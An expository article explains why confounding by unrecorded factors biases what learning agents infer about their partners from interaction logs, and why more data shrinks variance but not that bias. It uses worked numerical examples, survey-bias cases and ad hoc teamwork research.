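# Why more interaction data does not cure confounded inference in learning agents, and which observations do

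## How an agent learns about its partners, and what confounding means

A learning agent is a program that uses records of past events to improve its choices. Many learning agents interact with others, such as a purchasing program that negotiates with an unfamiliar seller or a robot that shares a kitchen with a person. Here, a *partner* is any person or agent whose behaviour the learning agent tries to predict or respond to, whether or not the two share a goal. *Interaction data* are the records of what each party did and what followed.

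Confounding occurs when a third factor influences both an action and its outcome, so that the two are correlated for some reason other than the action's effect. This can make conclusions drawn from such records wrong, and if nobody recorded the factor, the records may show no sign of the problem. Epidemiologists and economists have worried about confounding for decades, mostly when studying treatments and policies. It matters just as much when the "treatment" is one agent's action toward another and the outcome is the other agent's response.

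### What there is to know about a partner

The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) defines a model of another agent as a function that takes some part of the observed interaction history and predicts something about that agent, such as its next action, its class of behaviour ("aggressive" or "defensive", for example), or its current goals. The idea goes back at least to fictitious play, a 1951 procedure in which each player models the other by counting how often that player has made each move.

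Predicting the next action is the simplest of these tasks. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, trained a predictor on bargaining and negotiation games between 13 agents, each built on a different large language model. They then tested it on 91 unfamiliar agents built by student teams at a hackathon. For each new agent, the predictor received a handful of complete earlier games and forecast whether the agent would accept the current offer or what it would propose next. The score depends only on whether the forecast matches what the agent then did.

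An agent may also try to infer its partner's *type*, a lasting hidden characteristic that determines how the partner behaves. This inference is central to ad hoc teamwork, the problem of cooperating with strangers without prior arrangement. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) describes the dominant method as Bayesian. The agent starts with a list of possible types, each a rule for choosing actions, and assigns each a probability. Whenever the partner acts, the agent raises the probability of the types that made that action likely and lowers the probability of the others. In *ReCollab* (2025), a language model infers the type, and the agent then plays the strategy that works best with that type.

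The same arithmetic works for hidden states that change over time. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) built an agent for the cooperative cooking game Overcooked that continually updates its belief about which skill its partner is currently carrying out. They also counted how often an agent identified its partner's skill correctly but still continued with a skill that did not complement it, so an accurate prediction evidently does not guarantee a sensible response.

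An agent can also ask how its partner would respond if the agent acted differently. For example, would a seller still accept a price five per cent lower, or will a colleague return the favour if the agent helps? These questions are causal because each compares what follows one action with what would have followed another, with the same partner in the same circumstances. Forecasting the partner's next move or guessing the partner's type doesn't require that comparison, only a regularity in past behaviour, whatever caused it.

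It is easy to move from a predictive question to a causal one without noticing. Forecasting whether the seller will accept the offer now on the table is prediction. Using the same forecaster to pick the best of twenty possible offers raises a causal question, and the forecaster's accuracy on past offers may be no guide to how well it answers that question. Past buyers had reasons for their offers, and some of those reasons may be related to what the seller would accept. Shapira and colleagues studied controlled games rather than marketplace records partly "to avoid real-world logging confounds".

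### Seeing and doing

Data are *observational* when whoever acted chose as usual, perhaps in response to unrecorded factors. An *intervention*, written do(a), sets the action to a from outside, so the action carries no information about its usual causes. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, defines do(a) using a model with one equation for each variable, describing how that variable gets its value. He replaces the action's equation with the constant a and leaves the other equations unchanged. P(y | do(a)) is the distribution of outcomes in this altered model. The ordinary conditional probability P(y | a) comes from the unaltered model and is the frequency of outcome y among the cases in which the action happened to be a. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, call observing "seeing" and intervening "doing".

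*Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (Gasse, Grasset and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot car that learns from recordings of human drivers. The drivers have a wider field of view than the car's camera, so they brake for someone waiting to cross before that person walks into the camera's view. The recordings therefore show people appearing in front of the car after the driver brakes. A naive learner whose goal is to avoid hitting anyone might infer that it should never brake.

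The simplest graph of the problem has three nodes, for the action A, the outcome Y and the hidden factor U. The arrow from A to Y represents the effect of interest, and two other arrows run from U to A and from U to Y. A and Y can therefore be associated both through A's effect on Y and through their shared dependence on U. An intervention on A removes the arrow from U to A, so the only remaining association between A and Y comes from A's effect on Y.

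U in this graph is a *confounder*, a factor that influences both an action and its outcome and so creates a correlation that is not the action's effect. Correlation with both the action and the outcome can be checked from data alone, but it is not enough to make a factor a confounder. Suppose that help makes a partner grateful and that gratitude makes it reciprocate. Gratitude correlates with both the help and the reciprocation, but it is part of how the help works and does not confound the effect. Requiring that the factor also precede the action is still not enough. In *On the definition of a confounder*, VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) point to some earlier factors that correlate with both action and outcome, but for which adjustment introduces a bias that was not there before. They first define the absence of confounding. An effect is unconfounded, given some set of factors, if among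 cases alike on those factors the choice of action carries no information about how things would have turned out under either action. A confounder is then a member of some set that meets this condition and from which nothing can be dropped without violating it.

*Bias* is the gap between an estimate's average and the true value, and confounding bias is the part of that gap that remains with unlimited data. *Variance* is how much an estimate varies from one sample to another, and it shrinks as the sample grows. A quantity is *identified* if unlimited data of the given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine its value. In Pearl's formal definition, a quantity is identified if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and generate the same observable data also agree on its value.

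### A partner with time to spare

In a numerical example, two agents work alongside each other in rounds. In each round, the first agent, called the logged agent, either helps its partner (A=1) or does not (A=0), and the partner then either reciprocates (Y=1) or does not (Y=0). A log records A and Y. Another agent, the learner, will later replace the logged agent and has only this log to learn from.

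The log does not include U, which is whether the partner has time to spare in a given round, although the logged agent could see it. U is drawn independently each round, and the partner has time (U=1) with probability 0.5. The logged agent prefers to help partners who have time to work with it, so it helps with probability 0.8 when U=1 and 0.2 when U=0.

A partner with time reciprocates with probability 0.7 after help and 0.8 without it. A partner without time reciprocates with probability 0.2 after help and 0.3 without it. Help lowers the chance of reciprocation by 0.1 in either case, perhaps because dealing with it uses up some of the partner's attention. Having time raises the chance by 0.5, with or without help.

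| Partner's situation | Logged agent's action | Share of all rounds | Chance of reciprocation | Share of all rounds that end in reciprocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to spare (U=1) | Helps (A=1) | 0.40 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| Time to spare (U=1) | Does not help (A=0) | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| No time (U=0) | Helps (A=1) | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| No time (U=0) | Does not help (A=0) | 0.40 | 0.3 | 0.12 |

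Without a record of U, the reader of the log sees the rows only in merged form. The logged agent helped in 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50 of all rounds, and 0.28 + 0.02 = 0.30 of all rounds combined help with reciprocation. So

P(Y=1 | A=1) = 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60.

For the rounds without help the same sum gives

P(Y=1 | A=0) = (0.08 + 0.12) / 0.50 = 0.40.

Help goes with 0.20 more reciprocation. On the face of it, helping pays.

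Now let something outside the situation set the action. The partner still has time in half the rounds, whatever the agent does, so each rate is an even average over the two situations:

P(Y=1 | do(A=1)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45

P(Y=1 | do(A=0)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55.

The true effect of helping is −0.10, but the estimate from the log is +0.20. The estimate has the wrong sign and a confounding bias of 0.30.

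That 0.30 arises because the logged agent helped more often when its partner had time to spare. Partners had time to spare in 80 per cent of the rounds in which the agent helped, but in only 20 per cent of the rounds in which it did not. Comparing help with no help therefore also compares mostly free partners with mostly busy ones. The share of free partners differs by 0.6 and the effect of being free is 0.5, which gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

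Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, set out the general case, in which a logged agent may have used information that is missing from the dataset and the learner's policy cannot. Leaving aside any context that both can see, their two formulas are

P(y | a) = Σ P(y | a, u) P(u | a)

P(y | do(a)) = Σ P(y | a, u) P(u)

with each sum running over the values of u. They differ in a single term. The first weights the hidden situations by how often each accompanied action a in the log, the second by how often each occurs at all. In the example the weights on "time to spare" after help are 0.8 and 0.5.

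### Who chooses the action

The figure of 0.60 is correct as a prediction. Suppose a bystander sees the logged agent help and bets on what the partner will do. The bystander cannot see whether the partner has time, but the agent's help is evidence that it does, and 0.60 is the right probability to bet at. It stays right as long as the logged agent keeps choosing in the same way. More generally, Pearl states that standard statistical methods handle prediction well as long as the conditions that produced the data do not change.

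When the learner takes over, its decision to help no longer carries information about the partner's time, because the learner has no such information when it decides. In the graph, as *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) describes it, there is no arrow from the hidden factor to the action when the policy depends only on what the learner can see. A learner that trusts the log will help in every round and expect reciprocation in 60 per cent of them, but it will get it in only 45 per cent. That is worse than the logged agent's overall rate of 50 per cent, and worse than the 55 per cent the learner would have got by never helping.

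Ordinary numbers can produce this kind of reversal. In one example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a clinic offers two treatments and keeps a record that omits patients' ages. When the example's one free quantity is set to 0.1, the better treatment cures the youngest 40 per cent of patients and the worse one cures the youngest 30 per cent. But the physicians give the better treatment only to the oldest fifth, and the worse one to everyone else. The record therefore shows no recoveries on the better treatment and a 37.5 per cent recovery rate on the worse. If each treatment were given to everyone, the rates would be 40 per cent for the better and 30 per cent for the worse.

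Confounding can also completely hide a difference between two actions. Gasse and colleagues describe a door with two buttons and a light that is red 60 per cent of the time. Button A opens the door when the light is red, and button B opens it when the light is green. A colour-blind learner should press A, which works 60 per cent of the time, while B works 40 per cent. If the learner watches another colour-blind person, it will see those same rates, because that person's choice cannot depend on the colour. But if it watches someone who sees the colour and knows which button to press, the door always opens, so the two buttons look equally good.

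Confounding depends on whether the logged agent acted on something relevant that the learner lacks. Sometimes one can be fairly confident that it did not. A person playing an old Atari game, as Gasse and colleagues remark, presumably has only the picture and sound to go on. It is harder to be confident about partners, and the log cannot provide that confidence. Suppose that in a second world the partner's spare time plays no part. The logged agent tosses a fair coin to decide whether to help, and the partner reciprocates with probability 0.60 after help and 0.40 without it. The log has the same proportions as the log from the first world: 30 per cent of rounds with help and reciprocation, 20 per cent with help alone, 20 per cent with reciprocation alone, and 30 per cent with neither. Yet in this world helping does raise the probability of reciprocation by 0.20. Because two models fit the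 same data but disagree about the effect, the effect is not identified by Pearl's definition. More rounds of the same log would only give more precise estimates of the two reciprocation rates, on which the models already agree. To tell the worlds apart, the learner needs information from outside the log, such as a record of when the partner had time, or some rounds in which a coin toss decides whether to help.

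## Why more samples reduce variance but leave confounding bias in place

The log in the running example gives an effect of +0.20 for helping, when the true effect is −0.10. How far a longer log can close that gap depends on what the error consists of. A common measure of accuracy is the mean squared error, the average of (estimate − truth)² over all the samples that might have turned up. It has two parts:

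mean squared error = bias² + variance.

An estimate's error equals (estimate − its average) + (its average − truth). When the error is squared and averaged, the first term contributes the variance and the second contributes the squared bias. The cross term averages to zero because the estimate's deviations from its own average cancel out.

The learner's estimate is the reciprocation rate after help minus the rate without it. Suppose the log has n rounds, half of them with help. A rate p estimated from m independent rounds has variance p(1 − p)/m, so each of the two rates has variance 0.6 × 0.4/(n/2) = 0.48/n, and their difference has variance 0.96/n. The bias is 0.30 whatever n is. Therefore

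mean squared error = 0.09 + 0.96/n.

| Rounds in the log (n) | Standard error | 95% interval | Chance that the interval contains −0.10 | Square root of the mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.196 | −0.18 to 0.58 | 67% | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.098 | 0.01 to 0.39 | 14% | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.0098 | 0.181 to 0.219 | practically nil | 0.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00098 | 0.198 to 0.202 | practically nil | 0.30 |

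The intervals are for a log in which the estimate happens to be exactly 0.20, and the chances are calculated using the normal approximation. A valid 95% interval would contain the true value 95% of the time at every n, but this one is centred 0.30 too high on average. That error equals 1.5 standard errors with 25 rounds, 3 with 100 and 31 with 10,000, because more data narrow the interval without shifting its average centre.

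The learner's choices also get worse with more rounds. If it helps whenever the estimate is positive, it chooses wrongly about 85 per cent of the time with 25 rounds and about 98 per cent with 100, and is practically certain to do so with 10,000.

The law of large numbers still holds here. An average over independent repetitions converges to its expected value, and the estimate converges to P(Y=1 | A=1) − P(Y=1 | A=0) = +0.20. In statistical terms, it is a consistent estimator of that difference, but the difference is not the effect of helping.

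### Two worlds with the same log

A more sophisticated estimator than subtracting one rate from another would not remove the bias, because the same log fits both the coin-toss world described earlier, where help raises reciprocation by 0.20, and the spare-time world of the running example equally well.

Rounds are independent in both worlds, so the probability of a whole log is a product over its rounds. If k rounds have either both help and reciprocation or neither (each with probability 0.30), and the other n − k have just one of the two (each with probability 0.20), that product is

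0.30^k × 0.20^(n − k)

in the spare-time world and in the coin-toss world alike. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the log in one world divided by its probability in the other, is therefore 1. This holds for every possible log of every length, not only for typical ones.

By Bayes' rule, a learner's odds after seeing the data are its prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Here that ratio is 1, so a learner that starts at even odds between the two worlds is still at even odds after a million rounds. If it gives the coin-toss world probability p, its expected effect of helping is 0.20p − 0.10(1 − p), which is positive when p is above one third. Whether it should help therefore depends on the probability it assigned before seeing any data.

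A larger model doesn't change this, because the small one already fits. The numbers 0.60 and 0.40 fully describe how the partner's response varies with the action in the log, and a network with a billion parameters would learn the same two numbers. Testing on held-out rounds wouldn't expose the problem either, since those rounds come from the same logged agent and have the same confounding.

The argument extends to every estimator, meaning any rule that turns a log into a number. Both worlds produce the same logs with the same probabilities, so an estimator has the same average result in both. The true effects are 0.30 apart, so that average differs from at least one of them by 0.15 or more. Every estimator therefore has a bias of at least 0.15 in at least one of the two worlds, at every n.

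### The causal hierarchy theorem

The example's numbers were chosen to cause the problem, but Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that the problem is general. They sort questions into three layers. Layers 1 and 2 are the seeing and doing described earlier, and layer 3 covers counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who took a drug and died would have survived without it. A layer "collapses" to a lower one for a given causal model if every model that gives the same answers as that model on the lower layer also does so on the higher one.

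By the causal hierarchy theorem, the models for which any layer collapses form a set of measure zero, so a causal model drawn at random from a smooth distribution has probability zero of being one of them. The theorem compares models whose lower-layer distributions match exactly, so even exact knowledge of those distributions, which is more than any finite log could provide, would not distinguish the models. The result therefore holds at any sample size.

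Without assumptions, the distribution of observations (Layer 1) never determines all the distributions under intervention (Layer 2), as *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also states. Bareinboim and colleagues prove this by constructing, for observed variables that depend on one another, a rival model in which a single hidden variable sets all of them and none affects any other. In the running example, let a hidden variable take four values with probabilities 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30, and let each value fix both the logged agent's action and the partner's response. Helping then has no effect. The same log is now consistent with three worlds, with effects of −0.10, 0 and +0.20.

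Confounding can also hide a real effect, leaving no correlation in the log. In another of their examples, treatment and recovery are statistically independent, and half the patients recover. The same data would appear if the treatment did nothing, or if a quarter of patients would recover only when treated but happened never to receive the treatment. In the second case, treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from one half to three quarters.

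The theorem guarantees only that data alone leave at least one causal question open. Bareinboim and colleagues explicitly deny that it shows causal inference to be impossible, and much of their chapter works out which effects one can compute from observational data plus partial knowledge of what influences what. The theorem requires "knowledge at Layer i or higher", which can take the form of an assumption. A learner that knows the logged agent tossed a coin can rule out the spare-time world and calculate the effect, +0.20, directly from the log, but it must learn about the coin toss from another source.

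Summarising the data won't supply the missing information. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024), which studies models that group many detailed variables into a few coarse ones, proves a version of the theorem for inferences between these levels.

### Where a learner's beliefs settle

A Bayesian learner that weighs both worlds remains undecided. Most learners consider fewer possibilities. One whose model omits spare time might allow any reciprocation rate with or without help, but assume that nothing influences both action and response. Its beliefs about the two rates converge on 0.60 and 0.40, so it infers an effect of +0.20. Its model is wrong about causes but matches the distribution of the log perfectly, so no check of fit would reveal the error.

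Other learners have a *misspecified* model, one that cannot match even the observed distribution. An agent in ad hoc teamwork, for example, may have a list of partner types that omits the true one. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that, under certain conditions, the learner's beliefs still end up confined to a set of candidates, which he called the asymptotic carrier. This set contains only the true value when the model is correct, but it may contain several candidates when the model is misspecified, and the learner's beliefs need not settle among them.

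*Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended this kind of result to very flexible models and gave conditions for how fast beliefs concentrate. Beliefs concentrate on the candidates with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution. This divergence is the average amount, per observation, by which a candidate's log-probability for the data falls short of the true distribution's.

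Suppose a learner reads the running example's log and considers only two types of partner. A "reciprocator" reciprocates with probability 0.8 after help and 0.2 without it, and an "indifferent" partner reciprocates with probability 0.5 either way. Neither type fits. The divergence is about 0.105 per round for the reciprocator and 0.020 for the indifferent type, so each round adds an average of 0.085 to the log-odds in favour of indifference. Starting from even odds, 100 rounds typically bring the odds to over 4,000 to 1. Because the only other candidate fits worse, the learner becomes almost certain that help makes no difference to this partner, who in fact reciprocates less when helped.

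A learner's beliefs may also never settle, however much data it sees. Suppose a partner reciprocates half the time, but the learner considers only two types, a generous one that reciprocates 75 per cent of the time and another that does so 25 per cent of the time. Both are equally far from the truth. Each reciprocation triples the odds of the generous type and each refusal cuts them to a third, so the learner keeps swinging between near-certainty of one type and near-certainty of the other for as long as it watches.

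Berk's setting has a fixed source of observations. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) studies the harder case of an agent that acts on its beliefs and so affects what it sees next. In this case, the agent's actions also sometimes fail to converge.

### How large surveys go wrong in the same way

In each round of the running example, the two potential outcomes are what the partner would do after help and what it would do without help. The log contains only the outcome that matches the action taken. *When Is Causal Inference Possible?* (2025) points out that nobody observes both outcomes for the same case, so assumptions about the pair cannot be tested from observational data alone.

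The figure of 0.60 is therefore like a survey result. The population is all the rounds, and the question is whether the partner would reciprocate after help, but the answer is observed only in rounds with help. Surveys with self-selected respondents have the same weakness, although their error can sometimes be measured later, when the true figure becomes known.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an identity for the error of any such sample:

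sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here f is the fraction of the population that the sample covers, and σ is the standard deviation of the answers across the whole population. ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation between a member's answer and whether the sample includes that member. The identity follows by algebra alone. The error equals the covariance between answer and inclusion, divided by f. Inclusion is a yes-or-no variable with standard deviation √(f(1 − f)), so the covariance is ρσ√(f(1 − f)), and dividing by f gives the formula.

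In the running example, the population average after help is 0.45 and the rounds with help give 0.60, an error of 0.15. With f = 0.5 and σ = √(0.45 × 0.55) ≈ 0.50, ρ is about 0.30. For the rounds without help, the error is −0.15 and ρ is about −0.30. None of these values depends on the size of the log. A survey can eliminate its error by growing until it covers everyone, but adding rounds to a log leaves f at one half, because each round adds one observed potential outcome and one unobserved one.

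Random sampling works by keeping ρ tiny, typically around 1/√N for a population of N. Without it, a seemingly negligible correlation can make an enormous sample unreliable. From a large survey around the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a ρ of about −0.005 for people's willingness to report that they would vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1 per cent of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, are as accurate as a simple random sample of about 400. An interval calculated without accounting for the correlation would have to extend about 75 standard errors either way, instead of the usual two, to reach the true value. The sample contains no direct information about how responding relates to the answer, because everyone in it responded.

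In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three surveys between January and May 2021 with an unusually good benchmark, the official count of US adults with a first dose of COVID-19 vaccine.

| Survey | Approximate responses | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 percentage points |
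| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 percentage points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a week | 4.2 percentage points |

The smallest survey, Axios–Ipsos, did best, and its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. In April the Delphi–Facebook survey was no more accurate than a simple random sample of fewer than 10 people. The official counts had reporting delays, but even if they were off by 5 per cent, Delphi–Facebook's estimate would still be 14 to 20 points too high. A small survey can also be biased, but Axios–Ipsos recruited its panel from a random sample of postal addresses and gave internet access to people who lacked it.

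A biased sample may still be useful for some purposes. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, found the same problem in India, where about 25,000 weekly responses were as informative as a random sample of 2. But when they used the US Facebook survey to estimate the *change* in vaccination from one week to the next, its median effective sample size rose from 15 to 10,113. An error that is nearly the same in consecutive weeks mostly cancels when one week's estimate is subtracted from the next.

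The effect of helping is also a difference, but its errors do not cancel as they do in the weekly change. In the running example they are +0.15 and −0.15, so subtracting one from the other produces an error of size 0.30. If the confounding stayed the same across two periods, the change in the log's contrast between them would show whether the effect of helping had risen or fallen, but not whether it was positive to begin with.

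### Factors that were ignored and factors that nobody recorded

The surveys also show why it matters whether anyone recorded the factor behind the bias. Delphi–Facebook did not weight its answers by education or race. People without a college degree were underrepresented by nearly 20 percentage points and were less likely to be vaccinated. Giving their answers more weight could have corrected that part of the error. Census Household Pulse did weight on both education and race, but its estimate was still more than 10 points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues suggest political partisanship as one possible reason.

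In the running example, suppose the log also recorded whether the partner had time to spare. The learner could then estimate the effect separately for partners with and without time, and it would find the true effect of −0.10 in both groups. If it still reported +0.20, its estimator would be at fault.

The adjustment raises the variance slightly, from 0.96/n to about 1.06/n, because the log has few rounds in which a busy partner received help or a partner with time did not. With 10,000 rounds, a typical 95% interval would run from −0.12 to −0.08, and further rounds would narrow it around the true value.

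More data helps even more when many factors are recorded. Twenty yes-or-no factors make about a million combinations, and a modest log will miss many of them, so a longer log and a flexible model both improve the adjustment. This may be why the advice to collect more data so often sounds right, and it is right when the records include everything that matters and the difficulty lies in using them.

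If the log does not record a confounder, the learner cannot adjust for it directly. It can make an assumption about the missing factor or use a related measurement, but its estimate then depends on that assumption or measurement. The danger is that the learner cannot tell from the log alone whether a confounder is missing. A learner that has adjusted for twenty factors gets a precise estimate whether or not a twenty-first is biasing the result.

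### When a small bias matters less than variance

A bias of 0.30 is large, and in practice most biases may be smaller and most logs shorter than a million rounds. With few data, variance can be a bigger problem than confounding. In the running example, a bias b contributes less to the mean squared error than the variance does as long as the number of rounds n is below 0.96/b². This threshold is about 11 rounds for b = 0.30, 384 for b = 0.05, and 2,400 for b = 0.02.

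Small samples are also less likely to mislead, because sampling error makes their intervals wide, and a wide interval more often happens to cover the truth despite the bias. Meng calculates that the usual 95% interval still contains the truth about half the time when the bias is twice the standard error, and practically never when it is five times the standard error. In the running example, a learner with 25 rounds usually gets an interval that includes both −0.10 and zero, so if it relies on the interval, it will not choose between them.

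A large biased dataset can be more accurate than a smaller, less biased one. Meng compares a survey of 1 per cent of a population, with a 60 per cent response rate, against administrative records that cover 80 per cent of it but were not collected at random. The records give the more accurate average unless their data defect correlation is more than about 26 times that of the survey. A learner faces the same trade-off if it can run a few rounds in which a coin flip determines whether it helps. An endless log with a bias of 0.05 is as accurate as about 400 such rounds, so a learner that can run only 50 does better to rely on the log. If the bias is 0.30, 11 randomised rounds are enough to match the log.

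So the objection holds wherever the bias is small compared with the sampling error. The learner can compute the sampling error from its log. To estimate the bias, it needs something else, such as a rough idea of how strongly the logged agent's unrecorded reasons could have mattered, or a few rounds in which those reasons did not influence the choice of action.

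## Hidden common causes in data about partners

To guess how large a confounding bias might be, a learner needs some idea of where it could come from. In the running example, the hidden factor was temporary: the partner's spare time. Lasting differences between partners and the way agents came to interact can also cause bias. Even when actions are randomised, estimates can be biased if some partners have dropped out of the log.

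### Different partners under one label

An agent in ad hoc teamwork usually learns one response for each partner type, because it meets most partners too rarely to learn about them individually. But partners of the same type still differ. *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* (Xing, Gu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the danger with a pet-boarding shop whose owner has two ways of looking after animals and wants to know which is better for cats. The table gives the number of satisfied customers.

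| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kittens | 75 of 250 (30%) | 300 of 750 (40%) |
| Adult cats | 525 of 750 (70%) | 200 of 250 (80%) |
| All cats | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

Policy 2 does better with both kittens and adult cats, yet policy 1 looks better when the two groups are combined. This reversal, called Simpson's paradox, happens here because the shop mostly used policy 1 with adult cats, whose owners are easier to satisfy under either policy.

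Xing and colleagues call this *type confounding*. Their graph has the same shape as the running example's, with the individual partner (the "instance") as the common cause of the agent's policy and the outcome. The type is only a label that the agent derives from the instances, so knowing it does not remove the confounding. The agent can still choose the worse policy for a new partner that it has classified correctly.

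Write θ for the type, n for the instance, π for the policy and y for success. The earlier formulas for the observed and the adjusted rates then become

P(y | π, θ) = Σ P(y | π, n) P(n | π, θ)

P(y | do(π), θ) = Σ P(y | π, n) P(n | θ)

with each sum running over the instances. The shop boarded 1,000 kittens and 1,000 adult cats in all, so each group gets a weight of 0.5 in the second formula:

Policy 1: 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5

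Policy 2: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6.

The CTCAT method reaches the same result by weighting each interaction by P(π | θ) / P(π | θ, n). This is the rate at which the agent used that policy with the type as a whole, divided by the rate at which it used it with that instance. The shop used policy 1 with half of all cats, a quarter of kittens and three quarters of adult cats. Under policy 1, each kitten therefore has a weight of 0.5/0.25, or 2, and each adult cat has a weight of 0.5/0.75, or two thirds. The 75 satisfied kitten owners become 150 and the 525 satisfied owners of adult cats become 350, for a total of 500 satisfied owners out of 1,000.

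Xing and colleagues tested CTCAT on a game in which two predators must catch prey together. The learner controlled one predator and chose among four ready-made policies, one of which was best with every partner. The experimenters then skewed the mix of training partners so that a different policy seemed best. The skew swayed four existing methods and a version of CTCAT without the weights, while the full method's choices stayed consistent.

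CTCAT was also tested on two sets of real records. In a medical study, open surgery for kidney stones had a higher success rate than closed surgery for both small stones (93 against 87 per cent) and large ones (73 against 69 per cent). But open surgery went mostly to patients with large stones, so closed surgery had the higher overall rate, 83 against 78 per cent. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from its rewards, estimated 0.77 for open surgery and 0.83 for closed surgery. CTCAT estimated 0.84 and 0.79, close to the 0.83 and 0.78 obtained by applying the adjusted formula directly to the patient counts. In the other dataset, a magazine's overall renewal rate rose from 51 per cent in January to 64 per cent in February, even though the rate fell in all five categories of subscriber. CTCAT estimated 0.54 for January and 0.50 for February.

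The paper states that richer data cannot directly solve type confounding, because the graph stays the same however much data there is. This is true for an agent that pools all the partners of a type, but CTCAT solves the problem using data the agent already has. This works because Xing and colleagues assume that the instance is the only confounder and that the agent has full access to it. They acknowledge that an agent could in theory also get an unbiased answer by comparing the policies separately for each instance. In the previous section's example, the shop had recorded the confounder, the cats' ages, but ignored it. If it had not recorded the ages, it could not have calculated the weights, and a column of ages would have been the richer data it needed. Once the weights are in place, more rows help too.

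The experiment on the amount of data varied how long the agent watched its partner, not the number of training records, so it tests something narrower than the claim that more interaction data does not cure confounding. The agent watched for 5, 10 or 15 steps before choosing a policy, in a game that a well-trained pair finishes in about 16. With longer observation, most of the existing methods chose the best policy about 10 percentage points more often, but they remained about 40 points behind CTCAT. Watching longer gives the agent more information about its current partner but does not correct what it learned about the four policies in training.

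### Influence, similarity and shared surroundings

A learner may also try to infer whether other agents influence one another. Suppose the members of a team all spend a lot of time helping newcomers. They may be copying each other, they may have formed the team because they were already helpful, or they may have the same manager. Persuading one of them to help more will affect the rest only if they copy each other.

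The economist Charles Manski analysed this question for groups in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1991), published in a journal two years later, and called it the *reflection problem*. In a simple version of the fuller model from that period, a person's behaviour y is

y = α + βȳ + γz̄ + δs + ηz + u.

Here ȳ is the average behaviour in the person's group, z is a characteristic of the person, such as experience, and z̄ is its group average. s is the group's surroundings, and u is everything else, assumed for now to average zero in every group. The coefficient β measures how strongly people respond to the behaviour of others in their group, and γ measures how strongly they respond to the others' characteristics.

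Averaging the equation over a group puts ȳ on both sides. Solving for it, with β not equal to 1, gives

ȳ = (α + (γ + η)z̄ + δs) / (1 − β).

So the group's average behaviour depends only on z̄ and s, and cannot vary separately from them. Substituting it into the first equation gives

y = α/(1 − β) + [(γ + βη)/(1 − β)] z̄ + [δ/(1 − β)] s + ηz + u.

Unlimited data would reveal at most the four coefficients in this last equation, but the model has five unknowns. Suppose y is hours of help and the coefficients on z and z̄ are both 1. Then η is 1, but two different explanations fit. If β is 0.5 and γ is 0, people copy each other's behaviour. If β is 0 and γ is 1, experienced colleagues make a person more helpful whatever those colleagues do. Now suppose a manager gives everyone a reason to help for one more hour. The average rises by 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 hours in the first case, because each person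 also responds to the others' increase, and by 1 hour in the second.

If the members of a group also share unrecorded traits, u no longer averages to zero within each group. Its group average then affects behaviour exactly as s does, so one cannot separate the two using these data.

The learner may not know who belongs to which group. Manski shows that the learner cannot infer this from behaviour alone, and that a model based on a wrong guess can appear to fit well. If every recorded characteristic of a person is used to define that person's group, the group average is already the best available prediction of the person's behaviour. A model in which everyone follows the group (β = 1) will then fit perfectly, regardless of what actually determines their behaviour.

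In the lecture *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), Manski compares the problem to watching a person and their mirror image move almost simultaneously. Someone who knew nothing of optics could not tell which caused the other's movements, even from "innumerable instances". Timing can help if people respond to the group's earlier behavior, but Manski warns that the analyst must then know the delay, and studies typically offer no evidence about it. *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions* (2000) calls instead for controlled experiments and for asking people how they perceive their interactions.

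### Shared plans and shared training

The common cause may be a plan that the partners share. For example, suppose two robots have agreed to carry a table to the kitchen. When the first turns left, the table swings left with it because the second is following the same plan. If a learner replaces the first robot and turns left without any agreement, the table may not follow. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) describes a graph of this kind, in which an unobserved intent influences the action and is correlated with the sequence of states. A model that learns only associations then cannot separate the effect of the action on the next state from that of the intent.

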